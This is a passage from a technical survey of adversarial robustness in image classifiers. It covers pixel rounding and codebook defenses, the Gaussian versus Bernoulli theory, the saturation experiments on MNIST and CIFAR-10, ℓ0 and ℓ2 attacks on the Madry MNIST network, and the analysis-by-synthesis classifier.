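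Rounding pixels to two levels and retraining gave an ordinary network its best result on CIFAR-10, 46.44% accuracy under attack. But the attack budget was only 2/255, and clean accuracy fell to 80.38%. An adversarially trained network without rounding did about as well against a budget four times as large, and its clean accuracy was 87.25%.

### Choosing the levels from the data

Chen and colleagues suspected that rounding failed because its levels are evenly spaced, regardless of the images. In their illustration, every image is a single pixel, with a value near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns every image into 1. Levels at 0.6 and 1 would separate the classes perfectly.

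They therefore derived a codebook, a list of allowed values, from the training images. For colour images, each code was a whole colour rather than a level in one channel. One method picks the most frequent pixel value, discards all pixels within a distance r of it, and repeats until it has k codes. The other, k-medoids, searches for the k pixel values that minimize the total distance from every pixel to its nearest code.

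A good codebook needs codes that are far enough apart that an attacker cannot push a pixel from one to another, and that represent the images well enough for a classifier to recognize them. MNIST allows both with one code for blank paper and one for ink, and the results there were practically the same as with plain binarization. On Fashion-MNIST, k-medoids raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 38.07% to 48.44%, so the choice of levels can matter. However, choosing the codes did not make the defense effective on photographs. With 300 colours taken from CIFAR-10 by frequency, an ordinary network had 7.60% accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255, or 20.50% after retraining. The adversarially trained network had 46.90% at 8/255, compared with 45.50% without rounding. The frequency method chose codes along the line of pure greys, where pixels are densest, so the codes were close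 to one another and far from any strong colour.

### When rounding provably works

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues analyzed an idealized model in which every pixel starts as one of a few true codes, at least a distance Γ apart, and then receives noise of at most Γ/8. They showed that with enough training pixels, the frequency method very probably finds every true code to within a small error ν. If Γ is more than 16ν, an attacker with a budget of up to 5ν cannot move any pixel to a wrong code.

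The noise moves a pixel by at most Γ/8, the attacker moves it by less than 5Γ/16, and the error in the estimated code adds less than Γ/16. The total is less than Γ/2, so the pixel is still closer to its own code than to any other. Rounding therefore gives the classifier the original picture with each true code replaced by its slightly wrong estimate, whatever the attacker does. The classifier only has to withstand small, uniform errors of size ν, although the attacker has a budget of 5ν.

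MNIST comes close to this idealized case. Its codes are 0 and 1, so Γ is 1 and the largest budget the argument could cover is just under 5/16, or about 0.31. But the assumption about noise fails at the grey edges of strokes. The argument allows no pixel values between 0.125 and 0.875, and nearly a tenth of the pixels in real digits fall in that range.

For real digits, Chen and colleagues replaced the assumption with a direct check. They found every pixel that the attacker could push to the other code and ran the network on every possible combination of those pixels. If the network classifies every combination correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed, whether or not it uses gradients. They applied this check to all 10,000 test digits, using the adversarially trained network behind the rounding step. A digit with n pixels that can be pushed this way needs 2ⁿ runs, so they gave up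 on digits above a limit of between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰ runs.

| ε | Proven safe | Error found | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.3 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

Most of the errors at ε = 0.1 are digits that the network misclassifies even unaltered. The 96.43% beat 94.18%, the best figure that Chen and colleagues knew of for that budget, which came from a considerably more elaborate method. At ε = 0.3 the check is almost uninformative, because the typical digit has 47 exposed pixels and so about 140 trillion combinations. The network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from the 4.31% that the check proves to the 97.24% measured under attack.

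The number of combinations an attacker can reach also indicates how hard a data set is to defend by rounding. For the median CIFAR-10 photograph and a codebook of 300 colours, Chen and colleagues estimated 300²⁷⁶ possible outcomes, as many as if each of the 1,024 pixels could reach between four and five different codes. Almost every image has others very close to it that an ordinary network misclassifies, so with that many outcomes the attacker will very probably find one.

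This part of the argument is a heuristic, not a proof. Chen and colleagues support it with another one-pixel example, in which the range from 0 to 1 is divided into m narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. If there are far fewer codes than stripes, each code covers both classes, so no classifier can be accurate. If there are about as many codes as stripes, the codes are so close together that a small change moves the pixel to the next one. The argument also applies to thermometer encoding, which sorts pixels into a fixed number of levels too and differs only in how it represents them.

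The same counting may explain why adversarial training on rounded photographs generalizes poorly. Chen and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked and rounded images until it resisted nearly every attack on its training photographs, but it resisted fewer than half of the attacks on test photographs. In their account, training corrects the network's answers for the rounded images that an attacker can reach from the training photographs, but an attacker who starts from a new photograph reaches different ones.

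## Experiments that change how binary the images are

Rounding helps most on MNIST, whose pixels are closest to two-valued, but MNIST also differs from photographs in size, colour, background and subject. Two studies tried to vary the pixel values while keeping the rest fixed. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial image in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*.

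### Gaussian and two-valued images

Schmidt and colleagues asked how many training images a classifier needs to resist attack, compared with how many it needs to be accurate on unaltered images. Their artificial images have d pixels and belong to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. One class has a pattern θ, the other has the opposite pattern −θ, and every image is a noisy copy of its class's pattern. The two models differ in the noise:

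- In the Gaussian model, x = yθ + σg, where g is a list of d independent draws from a standard bell curve and σ sets the amount of noise. The pattern's values are typically about 1 in size.
- In the Bernoulli model, every pixel is exactly −1 or +1. It matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ and has the opposite value with probability ½ − τ. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits inspired this model.

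In both models, the noise is low enough that a linear classifier can reach 99% accuracy on clean images from one training image. It multiplies each pixel of the new image by the matching pixel of the training image, adds up the products, and takes the sign of the sum.

Suppose a Gaussian image has 10,000 pixels, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and σ is 5. If the training image and the new image belong to the same class, the sum averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so errors are rare. But because the weights come from a single training image, they are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4, and the pattern contributes only 1. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.25, a twentieth of σ, against the sign of its weight lowers the sum by about 10,200, which brings its average to about zero. If the classifier averages ten training images instead, much of the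 noise in the weights cancels. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 3,800, and the classifier withstands it.

The table gives the number of training images needed in each model, leaving out constant factors.

| Goal | Gaussian model | Bernoulli model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness with a linear classifier | ε²√d is enough | more than ε²d / log d, and impossible for ε above 3τ |
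| Robustness with any classifier | more than ε²√d / log d | 1, for any ε below 1 |

With a fixed perturbation budget ε, the number of Gaussian images needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of pixels, while one image remains enough for clean accuracy. Linear classifiers need a similar number of images under the Bernoulli model, roughly ε²d, because the budgets they can withstand shrink as d grows, and at those budgets ε²d is again about √d.

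### Why a threshold helps in only one model

In the Bernoulli model, thresholding each pixel at 0 restores its original value of −1 or +1 whenever ε is below 1, which removes the need for extra training data. These pixels range from −1 to 1, so an ε of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on MNIST's 0-to-1 scale.

Gaussian pixels can take values right next to any cut-off. In the example with σ = 5, a shift of 0.25 pushes about 200 of the 10,000 pixels across zero, all in the attacker's favor. If the classifier also rounds its one training image, the shift lowers the sum by about 390, which is more than the average sum of about 250 for a new image of the same class.

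Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other classifier does better. After n images, a learner's best estimate of θ is a shrunken average of those images, whose values are typically about √(n/(σ² + n)) in size. If every value in that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. Given what the learner has seen, the two classes then look identical, so any classifier gets about half of the attacked images wrong. The same shift on two-valued images would leave two separate clusters of pixel values, which a cut-off can separate.

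The theorem does not show that photographs behave like Gaussian images. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may be less noisy and that a good algorithm could start with some knowledge of the pattern. Later theory has mostly refined their result. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) extended it to changes measured by any norm, with tight upper and lower bounds, according to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020). *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses the same Gaussian model to argue that the extra images do not need labels.

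### A thresholding layer on real images

The theory predicts that robustness requires more training data than clean accuracy, and that thresholds reduce this extra requirement on MNIST but not on photographs. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on different-sized subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, so even digit recognition requires extra data when the digits come from photographs.

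The shortage was clearest on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network resisted nearly every attack on its training photographs but only 47% of attacks on test photographs. On MNIST the gap was small, and accuracy under attack was about 90% on test digits.

Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed channels, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). The networks then reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer training digits, with or without adversarial training. At ε = 0.1, the layer gave an ordinarily trained network nearly state-of-the-art robustness. The original first layer could have learned the same filters, so the change only reduced what the network could represent. The researchers conjecture that thresholding is behind many of the successful defenses on MNIST.

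This result seems to conflict with the hand-built thresholds of Mądry and colleagues, which PGD defeated on every digit. The size of the allowed perturbation probably explains much of the difference. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can fade solid ink from 1 to 0.9, which lowers the first channel's output from 0.9 to 0.8. At ε = 0.3, fading ink to 0.7 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4. Schmidt and colleagues evaluated their networks with only 20 steps of PGD, and thresholds can make gradients misleading, so the layer's benefit may be somewhat smaller than it appeared.

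On CIFAR-10, thresholding filters made no significant difference. This agrees with the theory but tests it only weakly, because at the usual budget of 8/255 the same formulas put the cut-offs at about 0.03 and 0.97. Nearly all colour values lie between them, so the first channel would pass the photograph through almost unchanged and the second would almost always be zero.

### Recoding the same images

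Ding and colleagues began by observing that recoding images can change how robustly a classifier can label them without changing how accurately it can do so. If a transformation can be undone, the best possible classifier is equally accurate on the old and new images, because it can undo the transformation first. But the attacker perturbs the transformed images, so the same perturbation budget may do more or less damage.

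One example uses images whose pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the label depends only on whether one particular pixel exceeds ½, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε succeeds on a fraction 2ε of the images, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. The images can be rearranged, one to one, so that the label depends on whether the average of all d pixel values exceeds ½. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker now succeeds on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of the images. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, where d = 3,072, that is about 92% at the same ε.

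To test this on real images, they made MNIST less binary and CIFAR-10 more binary. They trained and tested a new network on each version, so unfamiliar test images cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

### Smoothing MNIST

The researchers replaced every pixel in each digit with the average of a surrounding square, then kept the darker of the original and the average at each pixel. Ink stays solid, while blank pixels near a stroke turn grey. For example, if a blank pixel's 3-by-3 square includes three ink pixels, its value rises from 0 to 0.33, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can then push it past a cut-off at 0.5. Wider squares spread the grey further. The researchers also made a binarized version by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. The digits stayed readable in all versions.

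The network had the same layer sizes as the contest network. The table gives its accuracy on test digits, with PGD attacks of 40 steps at ε = 0.3.

| MNIST version | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, square of 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
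| 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
| 7 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Smoothing barely affected clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell by 12 points between the original digits and the most smoothed ones. The attack was fairly weak. More steps and restarts lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' original network by about four further points, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring rows mean little, but the steady decline over the whole range is harder to dismiss.

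Binarized digits are easier to defend in these experiments than in the rounding defenses, because the attacker starts from an image that is already black and white. Changing a pixel by up to 0.3 then can't move it across a cut-off at 0.5, so a network that rounded its inputs would be immune to such changes. The results come close to this, with robust accuracy within one percentage point of clean accuracy.

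In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues used a training method that also proves an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause. The limit was 3.00% on binarized digits, with 97.65% clean accuracy, but the same method could only lower it to 37.70% on the original digits. The gap came from rounding the grey pixels, which are roughly a tenth of the total. Masked gradients cannot explain it, because the limit does not depend on any attack.

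Even on the most smoothed digits, networks kept 83.1% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, nearly twice what CIFAR-10 networks achieve at a tenth of that budget. Smoothing doesn't change the inside of strokes or the background far from them, so it removes only part of what makes MNIST easy to defend.

### Saturating CIFAR-10

For photographs, they pushed each colour value x away from the middle of its range:

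x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

The saturation level p sets how far pixel values move towards 0 or 1. At p = 2 the image is unchanged. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4, 0.83 at p = 8, and 1 at p = ∞. Levels below 2 pull values towards 0.5 instead. People can still recognize the photographs even when heavily saturated.

The network was a wide ResNet, and the budget was 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images on which the attack could not change the network's prediction, whether or not it was correct.

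| Saturation level p | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| 1.75 | 95.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 2.25 | 94.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| 2.5 | 94.8% | 84.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
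| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Robust accuracy rose by 35 points between levels 2 and 8, while clean accuracy under ordinary training fell by less than two. The photographs, labels, network and budget were the same, so the change in pixel values must have caused the rise.

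If the original colour values were spread evenly, about 190 of the 3,072 values in a photograph would lie within 8/255 of a cut-off at 0.5. Saturation would leave about 12 of these at level 4 and none in most photographs at level 8. Robust accuracy stops rising at about the level where almost no values remain that close to the cut-off.

The adversarially trained networks probably learned something close to that cut-off. From level 4 onwards their clean accuracy stays near 80%, about what an ordinary network reaches at p = ∞, where only two values per colour channel remain. At level 8, an ordinary network still reaches 93.3%, because the original shades survive as small differences near 0 and 1. An attacker can erase many of those differences, so a robust network cannot rely on them. Saturated photographs are therefore easy to defend only for a classifier that ignores most of their shading,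 which lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points, compared with close to zero on MNIST.

Saturation also weakens the attacker by pushing mid-range pixel values further apart. Values of 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart in the original photograph, so an attacker can easily turn one into the other. At level 8 they are 0.38 apart, twelve times the budget. The experiment therefore changes both the distribution of pixel values and the size of the budget relative to the differences between pixels. On MNIST, too, the gap between ink and paper matters only relative to ε.

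### Other explanations that Ding and colleagues tested

Ding and colleagues checked whether two simpler properties could account for their results. An attacker can only raise a pixel at 0 and lower a pixel at 1, so there is less room to change a black-and-white image than a grey one. When the researchers let the attack push pixels outside the range from 0 to 1, robust accuracy on binarized MNIST fell from 98.1% to 96.1%, and on every other version it changed by at most 0.3 points.

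They also considered the distance between classes, which grows as pixels move towards 0 and 1. They measured it as the ℓ2 distance from images of each class to their nearest neighbours in other classes, then shrank the contrast of the original and binarized digits until it matched that of the smoothed digits. At the matched distance of 7.12, accuracy under attack was 91.3% on smoothed digits, 94.6% on original digits and 98.6% on binarized ones, so distance between classes does not fully explain robustness. The threshold explanation fits better, because the shrunken binarized digits still have a gap of 0.82 between ink and paper, and a cut-off in the middle still works under any attack smaller than 0.41.

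On the MNIST versions, robust accuracy levelled off at 27,000 training images, while on the CIFAR-10 versions it kept rising up to the full training set. Networks trained on the original photographs had 90.3% accuracy under attack on training images and 43.2% on test images. Networks trained on fully saturated images (p = ∞) had 99.9% and 79.7%, almost the same as their clean accuracies of 99.9% and 80.0%. Saturation had removed the need for extra data that comes with robustness, as the Bernoulli model would predict, but the networks still had the ordinary difficulty of recognizing new photographs.

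### What else separates digits from photographs

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the gap in robustness between them. Variety within a class or cluttered backgrounds might. Fashion-MNIST helps separate these factors from pixel values because its clothing pictures have plain backgrounds like MNIST's. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over these pictures, which leaves only outlines in two pixel values, and repeated the MNIST experiment on both the original and the edge-detected versions.

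| Data set | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Its outlines | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines are harder to classify but much easier to defend, so a harder task does not have to mean lower robustness. They advise choosing benchmarks that are "harder in the right way". They also brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure might. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy varied widely.

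Later work suggests that the task matters as well as the images. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, averaged each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained some networks to classify the digit and others to classify the object, so both groups received nearly the same pixel values. After the first pass through the training data, the digit classifiers were more robust in all three architectures. They were still generally less robust than networks trained on plain MNIST.

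That result qualifies the findings of Ding and colleagues but doesn't contradict them. Kunhardt and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, on networks without adversarial training, and a stronger attack would probably fool nearly all of those networks. Their blend leaves a digit's strokes at half their original brightness, which is still a large and simple signal compared with the perturbation budget. Some of what they attribute to the task may therefore come from contrast.

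MNIST digits are also smaller than CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many values. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, resized MNIST digits to 14, 28 and 56 pixels across and trained an undefended network on each size. The network trained on the smallest digits was almost always the most robust to attack. They suggest that a smaller image gives an attacker fewer pixels to change, or that it forces the network to learn a better representation. They tested budgets only up to 16/255, about a fifth of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, so their result is weak evidence about the thresholds that matter at the larger budget.

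## Attacks outside the challenge's rules, and a classifier built to resist them

The MNIST challenge network withstood years of attacks, but the contest allowed changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Several researchers attacked the same network without that limit and fooled it easily. One group then built a classifier meant to resist several kinds of change.

### Rotated digits and flipped pixels

Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest of these attacks in an appendix to their paper on ensemble adversarial training. They rotated each digit by 20 degrees and then ran the iterative fast gradient sign method with the usual budget of 0.3. The Madry network and their own binarized network both classified only 65% of the results correctly. Rotation alone kept the error rate below 5%. When they also flipped five random pixels in each digit before the gradient attack, accuracy fell below 50%.

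Flipping five pixels alters 0.6% of the image and leaves the digit easy to read, but each flip breaks the contest's rules because it changes a pixel by about 1. Tramèr and colleagues picked the pixels at random, so an attacker who chose them deliberately could presumably do more damage.

Tramèr and colleagues do not explain why rotation helps the attacker so much. A rotated digit no longer lines up with the pixel grid, so the software probably blends neighbouring values and creates more of the grey pixels an attacker can push past a cut-off. The networks had also learned from upright digits and may have had less margin on tilted ones. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could add rotated digits to the training set, but they leave open whether anyone can list every kind of change an attacker might try.

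### Large changes to a few pixels

Sharma and Chen objected to the contest's limit itself, which they called an unrealistic constraint on the attacker. Their attack, the elastic-net attack or EAD, adds an ℓ1 term to Carlini and Wagner's search:

minimize c · ℓ(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

As before, ℓ(x′) pushes the image towards a wrong label, and a margin κ sets how clearly that label must win. The squared ℓ2 term barely penalizes tiny changes, so an attack that uses it alone tends to alter many pixels slightly. The ℓ1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the change. With β = 0.01, the value that worked best, it grows faster than the squared ℓ2 penalty for any change below 0.005. Faint changes therefore tend to disappear, and the attack concentrates on a few pixels.

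Sharma and Chen built adversarial examples against three ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture as the contest network, without using its weights, and tested whether the examples transferred to it. They set no fixed budget for EAD but reported the average size of the successful changes on 1,000 test digits. In the table, any wrong label counts as a success.

| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
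|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

At κ = 30, EAD's lengths correspond roughly to changing 67 pixels by about 0.5 each, and those of Carlini and Wagner's attack to changing 190 pixels by about 0.27 each. The network's lowest cut-offs are at 0.3, so a typical EAD change would push a blank pixel past them, while a typical change from the other attack would not. This probably explains part of EAD's higher success rate.

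EAD had a larger advantage when the attacker had to make the classifier output one particular wrong label. It succeeded up to 98.5% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the best version of PGD.

Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's sparse changes look milder than PGD's noise, which is visible even at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They support this with pictures of selected digits rather than a test on human viewers. The row of PGD pictures is also a weak comparison, because no classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5.

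The changes fall outside the original ℓ∞ claim and are also large by other measures. An ℓ2 length of 4.2 is about half the typical distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label. The experiment shows that the network can fail on legible digits outside its budget, but it gives little evidence of how small a change can cause a failure.

Sharma and Chen also retrained the network at larger budgets to see whether the defense could be extended. At 0.3 it kept 91.14% accuracy under the attack used in training. At 0.4 its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits. Exactly 11.35% of the test digits are 1s, so the network had almost certainly learned to answer "1" for every image. Sharma and Chen took 0.3 to be the largest budget at which the method works. But the 2020 paper on large perturbations trained a network at 0.4 that showed no signs of masked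 gradients, so the collapse was a failure of this training run, not a limit on what a classifier can do.

### Why gradient attacks missed the ℓ2 weakness

Mądry and colleagues had tested their network against ℓ2 changes themselves. In an early version of their paper, they wrote that it "retains significant resistance" to them, with quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. That budget is enough to turn 20 blank pixels into solid ink, since 20 changes of 1 have an ℓ2 length of √20, about 4.5. They noted that changes this large could confuse even a person. The good accuracy should therefore have been a warning, because a network can hardly be right about an image whose digit is no longer clear.

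The thresholds explain the failure, although their zero gradients conceal almost no useful changes from an ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can turn two blank pixels fully to ink, well past both thresholds. But the gradient at those pixels is still zero, so PGD's gradient steps don't target them. A random start hardly helps, because a change of length 1.5 spread over 784 pixels moves each by only about 0.05.

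In a later version, Mądry and colleagues withdrew the claim. They called it unlikely that the network was so robust and suggested that the thresholds were masking the gradient. To check, they ran a decision-based attack, which uses only the label that the network returns. This one, the Boundary Attack, works backwards from an image that the network already gets wrong:

1. Start from a misclassified image, such as random noise, however far it is from the original digit.
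2. Take a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original about the same.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the network still misclassifies it. Otherwise discard it and try another random step.
5. Repeat, adjusting the step sizes so that a reasonable share of the attempts succeed.

The attack gradually moves the image along the border between right and wrong answers, toward the point nearest the original digit. The flat region around that digit does not stop the attack, because it starts outside the region, with large changes already made to the image.

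With 2,000 steps, the attack showed that the network was much more fragile against ℓ2 changes than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinarily trained one. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran many attacks on the contest network and recorded its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and the median size of the smallest change that fooled it.

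| ℓ2 attack on the Madry network | Accuracy at 1.5 | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96% | 5.4 |
| DeepFool, a gradient attack | 91% | 9.0 |
| PGD | 88% | 4.8 |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 88% | 3.4 |
| Pointwise Attack (decision-based) | 71% | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack (decision-based) | 37% | 1.4 |
| Best attack for each digit | 35% | 1.4 |

An evaluator who used only gradient attacks would have reported 88% robust accuracy when the real figure was at most 35%. Estimating the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring the network's outputs did not help much. Small changes to a blank pixel don't affect the output, for the same reason that the exact gradient is zero. A black-box attack avoids masked gradients only if it makes large enough changes to the input.

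The ℓ2 claim was therefore false, unlike the ℓ∞ claim, which was true under narrow rules. The same three filters produced both results.

### Four criticisms of the best defense

Schott and colleagues argued that MNIST was still far from solved, even though many researchers considered it too easy. They would call it solved only if a model reached 99% accuracy on clean digits and an attacker could fool it only with images that people also found ambiguous. They made four criticisms of the Madry network, which they considered the most successful defense by far:

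- It overfits to the ℓ∞ distance and is highly vulnerable to ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes.
- It performs not much better than a network that simply binarizes its input.
- It assigns high confidence to images that no one would recognize as digits.
- The changes that fool it make little sense to people.

The first two criticisms rest on measurements of four classifiers: an ordinary convolutional network, a version of it that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 in training and testing, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the Madry network. Each table cell shows the accuracy remaining after the best attack for each digit, followed by the median size of the smallest successful change. Adding a budget of 12 pixels for ℓ0 allowed a comparison across three distances.

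| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ0, 12 pixels | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 19% (9 pixels) | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) |
| Binarized network | 98.5% | 38% (11 pixels) | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 34% (10 pixels) | 53% (1.5) | 22% (0.19) |
| Madry network | 98.8% | 0% (4 pixels) | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) |

The criticism of overfitting is strongest for ℓ0. Changing four pixels fools the Madry network on a typical digit, compared with nine for an undefended network. These figures come from the Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues designed for ℓ0. It scatters black and white pixels over the digit until the network makes an error, then restores the original pixels one at a time until restoring any more would undo the error.

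The Madry network's unusual first layer may explain why it does worse than an ordinary network. An ordinary filter combines 25 neighbouring pixels, so one stray pixel has only a partial effect on its output. Each working filter in the Madry network reads a single pixel, so it gives the same output for a stray pixel at full strength as for real ink.

The case against the Madry network is weaker for ℓ2 changes. Schott and colleagues write that the changes needed to fool it are as small as for undefended networks, but it kept 35% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, which is poor but better than the ordinary network's 8%.

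How the Madry network compares with a binarized one depends on the measure. Both have a median of 0.34, which supports the criticism, but at a budget of 0.3 the Madry network is 24 points more accurate. The medians match because the Madry network's accuracy drops suddenly just above that budget.

Their figure of 64% for the binarized network is also lower than the roughly 75% that Chen and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues measured. The attack behind the 64% figure had an extra step for binarized models, which may explain some of the difference. After finding an error, it moved each altered pixel back to its original value or to the cut-off at 0.5. A pixel that the attack had raised from 0.3 to 0.7 could drop to 0.5 and still round to 1, which halves the change. The networks differed too, so the comparison is rough.

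To test confidence on unrecognizable images, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of one chosen digit, stopping when the network gave that digit a probability of at least 90%. Both the ordinary network and the Madry network reached that level on images that still looked like noise. This is a defect, but it is different from vulnerability to small changes and falls outside the ℓ∞ claim.

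The last criticism is based on visual inspection of examples. The smallest ℓ2 changes that fooled the Madry network were clearly visible but did not make a digit look more like another digit. Schott and colleagues picked the examples at random, which guards against cherry-picking, but they did not test how people classify the images.

### One generative model for each digit

An ordinary classifier learns to separate the ten digits but isn't trained to respond sensibly to an image that resembles none of them. Schott and colleagues instead trained a separate model of what each digit looks like. Their classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), labels an image according to which of the ten models can best reproduce it.

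Each model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on images of one digit only. An encoder compresses an image to a code z of eight numbers, and a decoder G_y turns a code back into an image of the digit y. The code might describe how slanted or how thick a handwritten 4 is. Training also keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard bell curve, so that typical codes produce typical digits.

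The encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool, so Schott and colleagues discarded it after training. To classify an image, they search for the best code directly. For each of the ten models, they try 8,000 random codes, keep the best, and improve it with 50 gradient steps. The score for digit y is

ℓ*_y(x) = max over z of [ −KL(z) − ‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) ] + C

The squared term measures the error between the reconstruction G_y(z) and the image, and σ sets how much that error counts. KL(z) is a penalty that grows as the code z moves away from typical values, so a model cannot score well by using an unusual code to imitate a different digit. C is a constant. The score is approximately the logarithm of the probability that model y would produce the image, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest score.

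To get a confidence for each label, they turn the scores into probabilities with a small constant η:

p(y | x) = (exp(α ℓ*_y(x)) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α ℓ*_c(x)) + η)

On a clear digit, the largest exponential is much larger than η, so that digit gets nearly all the probability. On noise, every model reconstructs the image badly, so all the exponentials are tiny compared with η and each digit gets a probability of about 10%. In the noise test, ABS did not give high confidence to unrecognizable images. Adding the same constant to ordinary convolutional networks did not help them.

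A second version, Binary ABS, rounds each pixel at 0.5 before the search and multiplies each digit's score by a learned factor between 0.96 and 1.06.

### The lower bound

Because the score depends on distances between images, it changes gradually as an attacker alters the input. Suppose d_y is the distance from the image to its best reconstruction by the correct model, and d_c is the distance to the best reconstruction by the closest wrong model. An attacker changes the image by an ℓ2 length of ε. The correct model can still use its old reconstruction, which is now at most d_y + ε away. The wrong model's best reconstruction is still at least d_c − ε away. If the penalties on the codes are equal, the correct digit wins as long as d_y + ε is less than d_c − ε, or

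ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2

For example, if the 4-model's closest match to the image is at distance 3 and the 9-model's is at distance 5, no change smaller than 1 can make the classifier answer 9. The full formula also accounts for different penalties.

The bound averaged 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the test digits, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with a similar guarantee and 99% accuracy. The median ℓ∞ bound was 0.06, a fifth of the usual budget.

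The bound is not fully proven because it requires the true minimum distance d_c, and the search could miss a code that brings a wrong class's model closer to the image. Schott and colleagues consider this unlikely because the search covers only eight dimensions, combines many random codes with gradient steps, and gave very similar results with different random seeds. This is good evidence, but repeated searches could all miss the same code.

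### How well it resisted attack

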